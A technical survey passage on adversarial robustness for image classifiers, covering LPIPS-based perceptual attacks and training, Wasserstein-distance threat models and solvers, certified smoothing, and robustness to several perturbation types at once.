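At each position (h, w) of layer l, the network produces a list of activations, one for each pattern it has learned to detect. ŷ and ŷ₀ are these lists for the two pictures, scaled to length 1. The formula multiplies each difference between their entries by a weight from w_l, squares the results and adds them up. It then averages over the H_l × W_l positions and sums over the layers.

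Suppose a layer detects only two patterns, and the activations at one position are (3, 4) for one picture and (4, 3) for the other. Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) would contribute nothing, because they differ only in strength.

To fit the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, most on small patches of photographs. People saw a patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing networks, but nothing designed to fool a network. In the standard version of LPIPS, AlexNet stays fixed and training adjusts only 1,152 weights, so that the distances from the original to the two versions predict which one people chose. Weights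 cannot be negative, because a larger difference should never reduce the distance between two pictures, and about half of them ended up at zero.

LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with 69.8% of the human judgements, compared with 63.2% for L2 distance and 73.9% for other people. Without the fitted weights, AlexNet still reached 68.9%, so most of the improvement over L2 comes from the network's ordinary classification training.

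Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi therefore leave out the weights. They also take the square root of the sum and sometimes use a different network. Distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50, so an LPIPS budget of 0.5 is hard to interpret unless the paper also specifies the version.

### Attacking within an LPIPS limit

In an L∞ ball, an attack can return to the allowed set by clipping each pixel value that has changed too much. This doesn't work for LPIPS, because the distance depends on all the pixels together. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi developed two attacks that work around this. Both try to increase a loss L, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one.

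*Perceptual PGD* follows the usual cycle of a step and a return. It treats the network's activations as linear near the current picture, with a matrix J that records how each activation responds to each pixel value. The best step δ of LPIPS size η maximises

∇L · δ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

The solution is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L, which favours directions that LPIPS is barely sensitive to. If the loss rises equally fast in two independent directions, but LPIPS is ten times as sensitive to the second, the step goes 100 times as far in the first. Inverting such a large matrix is impractical, so the attack approximates the solution with five rounds of a standard method for solving linear equations. If the picture then lies outside the limit, Newton's method brings it back, usually in two or three steps.

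The *Lagrangian Perceptual Attack* (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty during the search. It maximises

L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

Here x̃ is the altered picture. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a round of the search ends outside the limit. After five rounds, it moves the picture back inside the limit if it is still outside.

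LPA chooses the length of a step by measuring how quickly LPIPS changes in the direction of the gradient. If a trial step of length 0.1 changes LPIPS by 0.02, a step that changes LPIPS by 0.05 needs a length of 0.25.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack. With a limit of 0.5, measured by AlexNet, one defended network kept 45% accuracy under perceptual PGD using a simple method to bring images back within the limit, and 29% using Newton's method instead. Under LPA it kept 2%, so a high score under perceptual PGD is weak evidence of robustness.

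Training alters pictures at every step, so it needs a faster attack. *Fast-LPA* makes a single run, raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the final step that brings pictures back within the limit. Some of its pictures therefore exceed the limit, so it is unsuitable for evaluation.

### Which changes do people notice?

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tested the threat model with paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw an ImageNet photograph and an attacked version for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers. Participants answered "different" for 4% of identical pairs.

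The table gives, at each of three limits, the share of attacked pairs that participants called different. The last column gives each attack's success rate at the medium limit against a network trained to resist that attack. The JPEG attack changes the frequency components that JPEG compression uses.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit | Success at medium limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
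| L∞ noise | 7% | 11% | 39% | 44% |
| L2 noise | 8% | 12% | 51% | 59% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% | 25% |
| stAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% | 35% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% | 31% |
| Perceptual PGD | 7% | 9% | 25% | 69% |
| LPA | 14% | 27% | 45% | 98% |

For L∞ noise, the three limits are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People noticed ReColorAdv most at every limit except the smallest, where it tied with LPA. At the medium limit, ReColorAdv used the same 6% colour budget as in its original paper.

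For each attack and limit, the study compared the average of each distance with the share of pairs that people called different. LPIPS based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with these answers, and even an untrained network predicted them better than L2 distance did. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, since raising an attack's limit increases both the distance and how visible the change is. Because the correlation is based on averages, it also shows little about individual pictures. For those, LPIPS did not reliably follow people's ratings in the SCOOTER study, although those raters never saw the originals.

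People can notice a change even when its LPIPS is low. The two perceptual attacks had the same medium limit of 0.5, but people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as Perceptual PGD's. Perceptual PGD may have stayed further below the limit, which would explain some of the difference. But a limit of 0.5 still allows changes that people notice in more than a quarter of pairs. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the true threshold may vary from picture to picture, in which case no single value of ε would suit them all.

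### Perceptual adversarial training

*Perceptual adversarial training* (PAT) is adversarial training with an LPIPS limit in place of the norm ball and Fast-LPA in place of PGD. In one version, a separate AlexNet measures the distance. In the other, the network being trained measures it with its own activations, so the distance changes as the network learns.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-50 networks. "All four" is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly under all four attacks (L∞, L2, stAdv and ReColorAdv). PAT used none of these attacks in training.

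| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | stAdv | ReColorAdv | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞ noise | 87% | 49% | 19% | 5% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| L2 noise | 85% | 40% | 48% | 8% | 54% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84% | 26% | 31% | 40% | 64% | 21% | 1% |
| PAT, own distance | 82% | 30% | 35% | 46% | 71% | 22% | 2% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 72% | 29% | 33% | 65% | 68% | 28% | 10% |

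PAT protects more evenly across attacks than training on one kind of noise does, but it is weaker against that noise. The version that uses the network's own distance measure did about as well as training on the worst of the four attacks, in a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version did better, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 23 percentage points below that of the ordinary network.

The tests on ImageNet-100, which has every tenth ImageNet class, added the JPEG attack, for a total of five. PAT with its own distance was 33% accurate under all five attacks, compared with 12% for training on L2 noise and 0.5% for L∞ noise. PAT's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 73%, compared with 89% for ordinary training. Training on the worst of several attacks, PAT's closest competitor on CIFAR-10, is missing from this comparison because it required too much computation.

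Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi explain that the protection is broad because attacks that look about equally strong to people have similar LPIPS distances, even though their Lp distances are very different. One LPIPS limit can therefore cover noise, warps and recolouring, while an L∞ limit would have to be very large to cover all three.

The size of the training attacks also matters. PAT beat networks trained specifically against stAdv and ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10, but doubling the usual budget for the specialised training raised accuracy from 54% to 76% under stAdv and from 65% to 81% under ReColorAdv, both above PAT. PAT is sensitive to its own limit too, as its accuracy under all four attacks fell from 22% to 6% when training kept every picture strictly within 0.5.

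PAT also does poorly within its own threat model. LPA reduced the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network to 10% and that of the best ImageNet-100 network to 2%. Some of LPA's changes were visible, but most went unnoticed at the medium limit, so PAT is still far from its stated goal.

### The distance can itself be fooled

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker can target it too. An attack can make the threat model wrongly exclude a change that people can't see, by giving it a large distance, or wrongly allow an obvious change, by giving it a small one. Most experiments have tested for the first kind of error.

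In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 examples from the data behind LPIPS. In each example, people had agreed unanimously on which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu added noise to the closer patch until a measure ranked it as more distant, changing no pixel value by more than about 4/255. The second column below gives the share of examples that each measure ranked as people did. The third gives the share that remained correct after the attack, calculated from the number of rankings the attack reversed. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and DISTS compares texture and structure using a network's activations.

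| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 20% |
| DISTS | 91% | 72% |

The attack took LPIPS from much more accurate than L2 to much less accurate. DISTS, another network-based measure, was more robust, but an attack that changes a single pixel still reversed 67% of its correct rankings.

These attacks work less well on a measure they were not designed for. Ghildyal and Liu used stAdv to make 2,726 pictures that fooled LPIPS, keeping only those whose changes they judged invisible. The pictures reversed 4% of the correct rankings made by L2, 6% by DISTS and 31% by PIM, another network-based measure. Combining several dissimilar measures might therefore help, although adding pixel noise to the same pictures raised all three rates.

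The result means that an invisible attack might still fall outside the LPIPS limit. PAT's results on ordinary L∞ and L2 attacks show that it still gives some protection. However, those attacks were not designed to increase LPIPS, and one that was might do more damage.

### Distances trained or built to resist attack

Adversarial training can make LPIPS more robust. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) refitted its weights on examples in which one of the two distorted patches had been altered with PGD. The gain in agreement with people was modest. For distortions made by convolutional networks, L∞ noise of 8/255 reduced agreement from 84% to 70% with LPIPS and from 83% to 75% with R-LPIPS.

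Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked two PAT networks for CIFAR-10 with versions of perceptual PGD and LPA limited by R-LPIPS. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 4%, compared with 2% to 27% when LPIPS set the limit, and they concluded that the PAT networks are completely vulnerable. The comparison is not quite fair, because the limit was 0.5 under both measures and R-LPIPS probably allows larger changes at the same number. In another test, pictures with a large LPIPS had a very small R-LPIPS. The researchers judged from sample pictures that the changes were invisible and did not test this with human raters.

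In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, a newer measure that combines three vision transformers. On a set of human similarity judgements, DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96% to 46% under a change of 0.5 in L2, and to 1% under a change of 2.

LipSim instead uses a *1-Lipschitz* network f, whose output can never move further than its input:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

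The network learns to imitate DreamSim and then trains on human judgements. Its output always has length 1, and the distance d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two outputs. It follows that changing one picture by δ changes its distance to any other picture by at most ‖δ‖₂. When LipSim ranks two candidates x₀ and x₁ by their similarity to x, nobody can reverse a correct ranking by changing x by less than

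R = |d(x, x₁) − d(x, x₀)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

For example, if the distances are 0.3 and 0.5 and the outputs for the candidates are 0.8 apart, R is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

LipSim agreed with people on 86% of unattacked examples, ten points below DreamSim, and on 72% when attacked with an L2 change of 2. Its guarantees are weaker than these test results. A version trained for larger margins had guarantees for 66% of examples at an L2 change of 0.14, but only 23% at 0.42.

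The certificate thus reintroduces the L2 ball that perceptual distances were meant to replace. It is still useful because it ensures that LipSim never assigns a large distance to a tiny pixel change. But a threat model must also rule out the opposite error, and the certificate does not, so a large, visible change may still produce a small distance.

A learned distance may not have to lose accuracy to become robust. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) adversarially retrains CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and uses its outputs to measure the distance between images. Before being fitted to human judgements, this distance did better than existing ones. After fitting, it matched the best ones and stayed robust. In a filter for sexual and other unsafe images, small changes completely defeated ordinary perceptual distances,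 while the robust one kept its high accuracy. These tests concern the distance itself, so they don't show whether it would make a better limit for training classifiers.

### Simpler alternatives

SSIM is easy to calculate and needs no trained network, but it agreed with only 63.1% of the judgements that Zhang and colleagues collected, no better than L2. They note that it was not designed for pictures in which things have moved. In Ghildyal and Liu's test, SSIM was also easier to fool with pixel noise than L2.

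A colour distance measures how different two colours look rather than how far apart their red, green and blue values are. ReColorAdv already limits its changes with such a distance, yet people noticed the changes in 42% of its pictures at the usual budget. A small colour shift that may be invisible on its own is obvious across a whole wall. Comparing colours pixel by pixel also fails when objects move, for the same reason that Lp norms do.

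A more promising option is the similarity index in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023), which uses linear prediction instead of a deep network's activations. The paper questions whether matching human preferences requires deep networks. But a measure that doesn't use a deep network can still be vulnerable to attack, as SSIM shows.

### Most evaluations still use pixel norms

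No perceptual limit has become standard in robustness evaluation. RobustBench's main budgets are still L∞ and L2 balls. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides 216,000 images attacked within L∞ limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, for testing detectors of AI-generated images. Dai and colleagues (2026) describe L∞ = 16/255 as the standard budget for attacks that must transfer to other networks.

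Papers now mostly use LPIPS to score images after an attack has made them. Dai and colleagues, for instance, report it alongside eight other quality measures because they consider no single measure perfect. Their method reduced LPIPS by 17% on average without lowering the attacks' success rate, but each attack still had an L∞ budget of 16/255, twice the budget at which people in the 2020 study noticed the change in 39% of pairs.

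One likely reason is that an L∞ budget means the same thing in every paper, and any program can enforce it exactly. An LPIPS budget depends on the network, the layers and the weights, and two attacks with the same budget can give very different estimates of robustness.

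## What does it mean to limit how far pixel intensity may move?

The Wasserstein distance between two images is the smallest total movement of intensity between pixels that turns one into the other, with each move measured as the amount of intensity times the distance it travels. It accounts for where the pixels are, which an Lp norm does not, and it involves no neural network, unlike LPIPS. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter proposed it in 2019 as a limit on adversarial attacks.

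The calculation first divides each picture's pixel values by their sum, so that the total intensity is 1. The distance is then

W(x, x′) = min Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ, Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = x′ⱼ and Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Here Πᵢⱼ is the amount of intensity that goes from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The conditions mean that the amounts going from each pixel add up to its intensity in the old picture, and the amounts going to each pixel add up to its intensity in the new one. The full table of amounts, Π, is the *transport plan*.

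Moving 10% of a picture's total intensity by one pixel counts as 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 toward the limit, whether the 10% comes from one bright pixel or a hundred faint ones. Moving 1% by ten pixels also counts as 0.1.

### What the distance allows

Small shifts and blurs move intensity only a short way, so they produce a small Wasserstein distance. When the black and white stripes from the first section shift by one pixel, their L2 distance from the original is the largest possible for a picture of that size. Their Wasserstein distance is 1, because all the intensity moves one pixel sideways, while the largest possible distance, from corner to opposite corner, is about 44. Wasserstein distance also grows roughly in proportion to the size of a shift. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) measured shifts of 5% and 20% of the width of MNIST pictures.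 The longer shift had about four times the Wasserstein distance of the shorter one, but only twice the L2 distance.

The distance can still fail to match how similar two images look to people. Moving half of each white pixel's intensity to the black pixel beside it turns the stripes into a blank grey square, at a distance of 0.5 from the original. The grey square is therefore closer to the original than the shifted stripes are, as it is under L2.

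Moving intensity between pixels can't change a picture's total brightness. The threat model needs a separate rule to keep the total the same, because scaling each picture to a total of 1 hides any change in it from the limit on distance. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter also let intensity move only within its own colour channel, so an attack can't turn a red car green by moving intensity from the red channel to the green one.

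The limit departs less from Lp norms than it seems. Moving intensity from one pixel to another lowers one value and raises the other by the same amount, and the intensity moves a distance of at least one pixel. Levine and Feizi (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Smoothing* that, for images with a total intensity of 1, every image within a Wasserstein distance of ε is therefore also within an L1 distance of 2ε. The Wasserstein ball contains only the images in that L1 ball whose intensity has not moved far.

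### Returning a picture to the ball

After each step, PGD has to find a transport plan as well as a picture to return to the Wasserstein ball. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so its plan has more than a million entries.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter used two shortcuts. They let intensity move only to nearby pixels, such as those in the surrounding 5 × 5 square, which reduces the plan to about 25,600 entries. They also solved an approximate problem. If w is the picture after the gradient step and z is the picture to return, their method, *projected Sinkhorn*, minimises

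(λ/2) · ‖w − z‖² + Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ · log Πᵢⱼ

while the plan from the original picture to z stays within the budget. The second term is an *entropy* penalty, which favours plans that spread intensity evenly. A larger λ gives it less influence. With this term, the best plan always has the form

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψ · Cᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ)

The method therefore needs only one number α for each pixel that intensity leaves, one number β for each pixel it reaches, and a single penalty ψ on distance. It updates these in turn until they converge. The α update ensures that all of each pixel's original intensity is assigned a destination, the β update matches the intensity arriving at each pixel to the new image, and ψ increases if the plan moves intensity too far overall.

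Within a budget of 0.1, the attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%, and adversarial training raised that to 76%. MNIST networks seemed much harder to fool. In a later test in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020), an ordinary MNIST network kept 97% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 and 40% at 0.5.

### A projection that stopped too early

Wu and colleagues found that projected Sinkhorn uses only part of the radius it is allowed. They made two random lists of 400 numbers that were 0.797 apart and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection would end at 0.5, on the edge of the ball. Projected Sinkhorn ended at 0.267 with strong smoothing and 0.437 with weaker smoothing, and failed numerically when they weakened the smoothing further. With a radius of 1, the list was already inside the ball and should have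 stayed at 0.797, but the method still moved it to 0.555 or less.

In an attack, this happens at every step. If the gradient steps are small, each projection undoes most of the progress, and the picture stays near the centre of the ball.

Wu and colleagues developed two replacements, both of which search over transport plans instead of pictures:

maximise L(Πᵀ1, y), subject to Π1 = x, Π ≥ 0 and Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ ≤ δ

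Here 1 is a list of ones, so Πᵀ1 is the picture that the plan produces, and δ is the budget. The exact version takes a gradient step on the plan, then finds the nearest allowed plan by adjusting a single penalty on transport. For a fixed penalty, the problem splits into a small, easily solved problem for each pixel. The method raises the penalty if the resulting plan exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. Each round halves the range of possible penalties, and the method usually finishes after 15 rounds.

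The other version uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection. It finds the allowed plan Π̂ that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it:

Πₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜ) · Πₜ + ηₜ · Π̂

A weighted average of two plans within the budget is also within the budget. This version still uses a little entropy smoothing to find Π̂, but it is faster than exact projection.

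The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under each attack. For projected Sinkhorn, it shows the weakest smoothing that ran without numerical errors.

| Data | Budget | Projected Sinkhorn | Exact projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95% | 63% | 68% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 58% | 1% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 90% | 30% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 66% | 3% | 4% |
| ImageNet (100 pictures) | 0.005 | 38% | 7% | 7% |

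The exact attack thus needed a budget of only 0.005 to do what the original attack had done with 0.1. In a CIFAR-10 picture whose values average 0.5, a budget of 0.005 is enough to swap seven pairs of neighbouring black and white values. A faint checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8/255 would need a budget of about 0.03, six times as much.

The corrections also undermine the early result for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network that Wu and colleagues trained with projected Sinkhorn had 41% accuracy under the stronger attacks at a budget of 0.005, whereas Wong, Schmidt and Kolter had measured 76% at a budget of 0.1. Training with the Frank–Wolfe attack instead raised accuracy at 0.005 to 57%. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.5, it raised accuracy from 0.6% to 60%.

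Wong, Schmidt and Kolter noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the picture, which suggested that the limit suited natural images. Wu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the smoothing. Their attacks moved intensity in only a few pixels when there was little smoothing, and the pattern returned when they increased it. Such concentrated changes may be easier to see. L1 attacks also tend to concentrate their changes, and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that capping the change to each value at 4/255 lowered one such attack's median LPIPS on ImageNet by about 68%.

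### Dimming and clipping

Hu and colleagues found a flaw in the threat model itself. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter had not included a rule that keeps total brightness the same. Dividing every pixel value by 30 therefore costs nothing, yet it made their adversarially trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test pictures. The original attack never exploited this, because it restored each picture's total brightness at the end. Hu and colleagues made that rule part of the definition. In their version, an altered picture must

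- lie within the Wasserstein budget;
- have the same total intensity as the original;
- have all its pixel values between 0 and 1.

The last condition required a change to the algorithm. The original attack clipped any value above 1 after the projection, which can push a picture back out of the ball. This rarely mattered when the attack used less than half of its budget, but in stronger attacks, clipped pictures exceeded the budget by 50% on average. Hu and colleagues therefore built an upper limit on each pixel into the Sinkhorn updates. This increased the running time on MNIST from 34 to 78 minutes, but starting each projection from the previous one's values reduced it to 38 minutes. Wu and colleagues instead correct the finished picture, and the accuracies above for their attacks include this correction.

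Hu and colleagues also took larger gradient steps and used the gradient's actual values, whereas the original attack used only their signs. The table shows the effect on the two networks that Wong, Schmidt and Kolter had adversarially trained. A budget of 100 is enough to move the intensity of 100 average pixels, about 13% of the total in an MNIST image, by one pixel.

| Network | Attack | Budget 50 | Budget 100 | Budget 500 |
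|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 100% | 94% | 83% |
| MNIST | Hu and colleagues | 68% | 39% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | 35% | 20% | 1% |

Both changes lowered accuracy. At a budget of 100 on MNIST, larger steps alone lowered it from 94% to 88%, and also using the gradient's actual values lowered it to 39%. At a budget of 500, larger steps alone lowered it from 83% to 12%.

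Networks trained on the stronger attack did better, with accuracies of 81% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 100. The CIFAR-10 figure may still be too high. Accuracy there stayed at 43% as the budget rose from 200 to 1,600, which suggests that the attack could not make use of the larger budget. A plain blur five pixels wide, which needs a budget close to 1,600 if a picture counts as 1,024 pixels, reduced the same network's accuracy to 35%.

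Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, takes the opposite view, that pictures don't naturally have equal total brightness. The attack therefore uses *unbalanced* transport, which penalises a mismatch in totals instead of forbidding it. It reduced the adversarially trained networks of both earlier groups to under 5% accuracy on MNIST and under 1% on CIFAR-10. But its distance is not comparable with theirs, so these figures don't show that the networks fail within the limits they were trained for.

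### Robustness to real shifts and blurs

The case for the Wasserstein distance rests largely on shifts, rotations and blurs, but training within the ball has given little protection against them. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary networks with their own trained ones on fixed changes:

| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 93% | 95% | 84% |
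| Shift by 20% of width | 48% | 49% | 94% | 82% |
| Rotation by 20° | 92% | 79% | 64% | 71% |
| Blur 3 pixels wide | 99% | 88% | 35% | 70% |

Only the blur on CIFAR-10 shows a large gain. Hu and colleagues attribute the lack of large gains elsewhere to the small budgets that networks can so far withstand. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel requires a budget of about 1, which is 200 times the budget at which Wu and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks. The 5 × 5 neighbourhood also rules out any shift of more than two pixels.

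They also suggest that the ball is too broad. It lets every pixel send its intensity in a different direction, whereas a real shift moves all the intensity the same way. Limiting how much the movements vary across the picture could help, but it would make the allowed set non-convex, and the existing algorithms don't work on such sets.

### A certificate from noisy flows

Levine and Feizi developed the first certified defence for this threat model, a form of *randomised smoothing*. The network labels thousands of noisy copies of a picture, and the defence returns the most frequent label. A small change to the picture can alter each label's share of the copies only by a limited amount, so a large enough majority guarantees that no such change will alter the result.

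Levine and Feizi add noise to the flows of intensity between neighbouring pixels, whereas the usual smoothing method adds it to each pixel separately. A flow of 0.01 moves 0.01 of intensity from one pixel to the next, and intensity moves further through a chain of such flows. If distance is measured in horizontal plus vertical steps, the Wasserstein distance between two images equals the smallest sum of absolute flows that turns one into the other. A limit on Wasserstein distance therefore becomes an L1 limit on flows, for which a smoothing proof already existed.

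With straight-line distance, and noise of scale σ, the label is certain to hold within a radius of

ρ = (σ/4) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. For example, if σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, the radius is 0.0025 × ln 199, or about 0.013. In practice, p is a cautious estimate from 10,000 copies, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

Noise on flows also damages the picture less. In a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, independent noise with variance σ² on each pixel gives the patch's total brightness a variance of 100σ². If the same noise is added to each flow instead, only the 40 flows across the patch's border change the total, so its variance is 40σ².

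On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.013, about twice what pixel noise achieved, and the smoothed network was 98% accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78% and the best median radius was only 0.0002, less than a twentieth of the 0.005 budget at which attacks using exact projection defeat ordinary networks. The smoothed MNIST network resisted the original attack at radii about 100 times larger than the certified ones, but because that attack was weak, the real gap is probably smaller. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the same defence to time series, with limited success.

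### Moving pictures instead of pixels

Most recent adversarial research that uses the Wasserstein distance puts the ball around a whole dataset, so probability moves between entire images. The budget limits how far images move on average, often measured in an ordinary norm. With four images and an average budget of 0.5, an attacker could change one image by 2 and leave the other three alone, whereas a pointwise attack could change each by at most 0.5.

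*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) trains networks against such attacks and treats ordinary adversarial training as a special case. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) also concern distributions. The two ideas can look alike. In *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2025) share one budget among many MNIST images and also write each image's change as a transport plan between pixels. But their cost is 2 for any move to another pixel, so the transport cost equals the L1 distance regardless of how far the intensity travels.

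The Wasserstein ball around a single picture has become rare in work on images since 2025. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests networks on twelve kinds of attack, including stAdv and ReColorAdv, but no Wasserstein attack. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) calculates the Wasserstein distance between single pictures, but uses it to find a picture as far as possible from the original rather than one within a limit. One likely reason for the decline is the amount of computation required, since every attack step needs a specialised solver, whereas an L∞ attack only clips values. Published results are also hard to compare, because the original definition and the corrected one allow different pictures, and accuracy at the same budget has varied from 66% to 3% depending on the solver.

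## Can one classifier resist several kinds of perturbation at once?

An attacker can try several kinds of change on the same picture and use whichever one fools the classifier. *Union robustness* is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every attack tested.

A network can do fairly well against each attack separately and badly against the union. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 40 of 100 pictures, and 10 pictures fall to both:

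| | Attack B fails | Attack B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Attack A succeeds | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Robust accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but union accuracy is 30%. Union accuracy would be 60% if both attacks worked on the same 40% of pictures, and 20% if they had no pictures in common. The average of the two robust accuracies is 60% in every case, so it can't replace counting the pictures classified correctly under both attacks. Some papers use "union" differently. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, defines "union robustness" as the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy.

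In practice, different attacks tend to succeed on many of the same images. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network against both L∞ noise and rotations and shifts. It was 89.6% accurate under noise, 85.6% under rotations and shifts, and 83.8% when the attacker could choose either attack for each image. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the last figure would be about 77%. Most images were either safe from both attacks or vulnerable to both.

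### A task where no classifier can resist both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, resisting one perturbation rules out resisting another. Their example has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, otherwise −y

x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), with η = α/√d

The first number is a single strong feature. Each of the others is normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, so it is almost uninformative by itself, but together they are informative. For example, with d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. The sum of the weak features averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct class about 98% of the time.

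There are two attackers:

- The L∞ attacker can change every number by 2η, here 0.04. That is too little to change the sign of x₀, but it moves the mean of every weak feature from η to −η, or the reverse, so their sum now points to the wrong class.
- The L1 attacker can make changes that add up to 2. That is enough to turn x₀ from +1 to −1, but it moves the sum of the weak features by at most 2, when the sum is typically around 200.

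A classifier that relies on x₀ resists the L∞ attack but fails against the L1 attack, and one that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Combining the features doesn't help. After the L∞ attack, an input of class +1 has an x₀ that usually points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An input of class −1 has exactly the same distribution after the L1 attack, because its x₀ has been flipped and its weak features still point to −1. A classifier can't tell these two cases apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 1/2, no better than answering +1 every time.

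For spatial changes, Tramèr and Boneh place the features on a grid and let the attacker move x₀ to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels each way give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. (Here x₀ follows a normal distribution around y.) Rearranging the weak features has no effect, because they all have the same distribution. A classifier can resist the movement by ignoring those N positions, but it then depends on weak features that L∞ noise can reverse. If it uses x₀ instead, the attacker can hide x₀ among the weak features. The average error is at least

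1/2 − O(1/√N)

so the best possible classifier gets closer to guessing as the number of positions grows.

The theorem does not prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for real images. As Tramèr and Boneh point out, their data are much simpler than real data. People recognise most pictures both after a small rotation and after the usual amount of noise, so these pictures must contain features that survive both. The theorem does suggest why networks have difficulty resisting both. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that networks learn superficial statistical patterns that resemble the weak features. Training against one attack could then push a network towards patterns that another attack can easily destroy.

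### How large is the trade-off on real pictures?

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks in two ways. Both run every type of attack on each training picture. *Average-loss* training uses all the resulting pictures, while *worst-loss* training uses only the one with the highest loss:

average loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in Sᵢ

worst loss = maxᵢ max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in Sᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the set of changes that attack type i allows. For rotations and shifts, x + δ stands for the transformed picture.

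A network trained on a single attack shows what is achievable against that attack, and the lowest such accuracy is a natural ceiling for the union. Worst-loss training came fairly close to it:

| Data and attacks | Worst-loss training, union | Ceiling from separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ with rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 71.0% |
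| CIFAR-10, L∞ with L1 | 61.1% | 66.2% |

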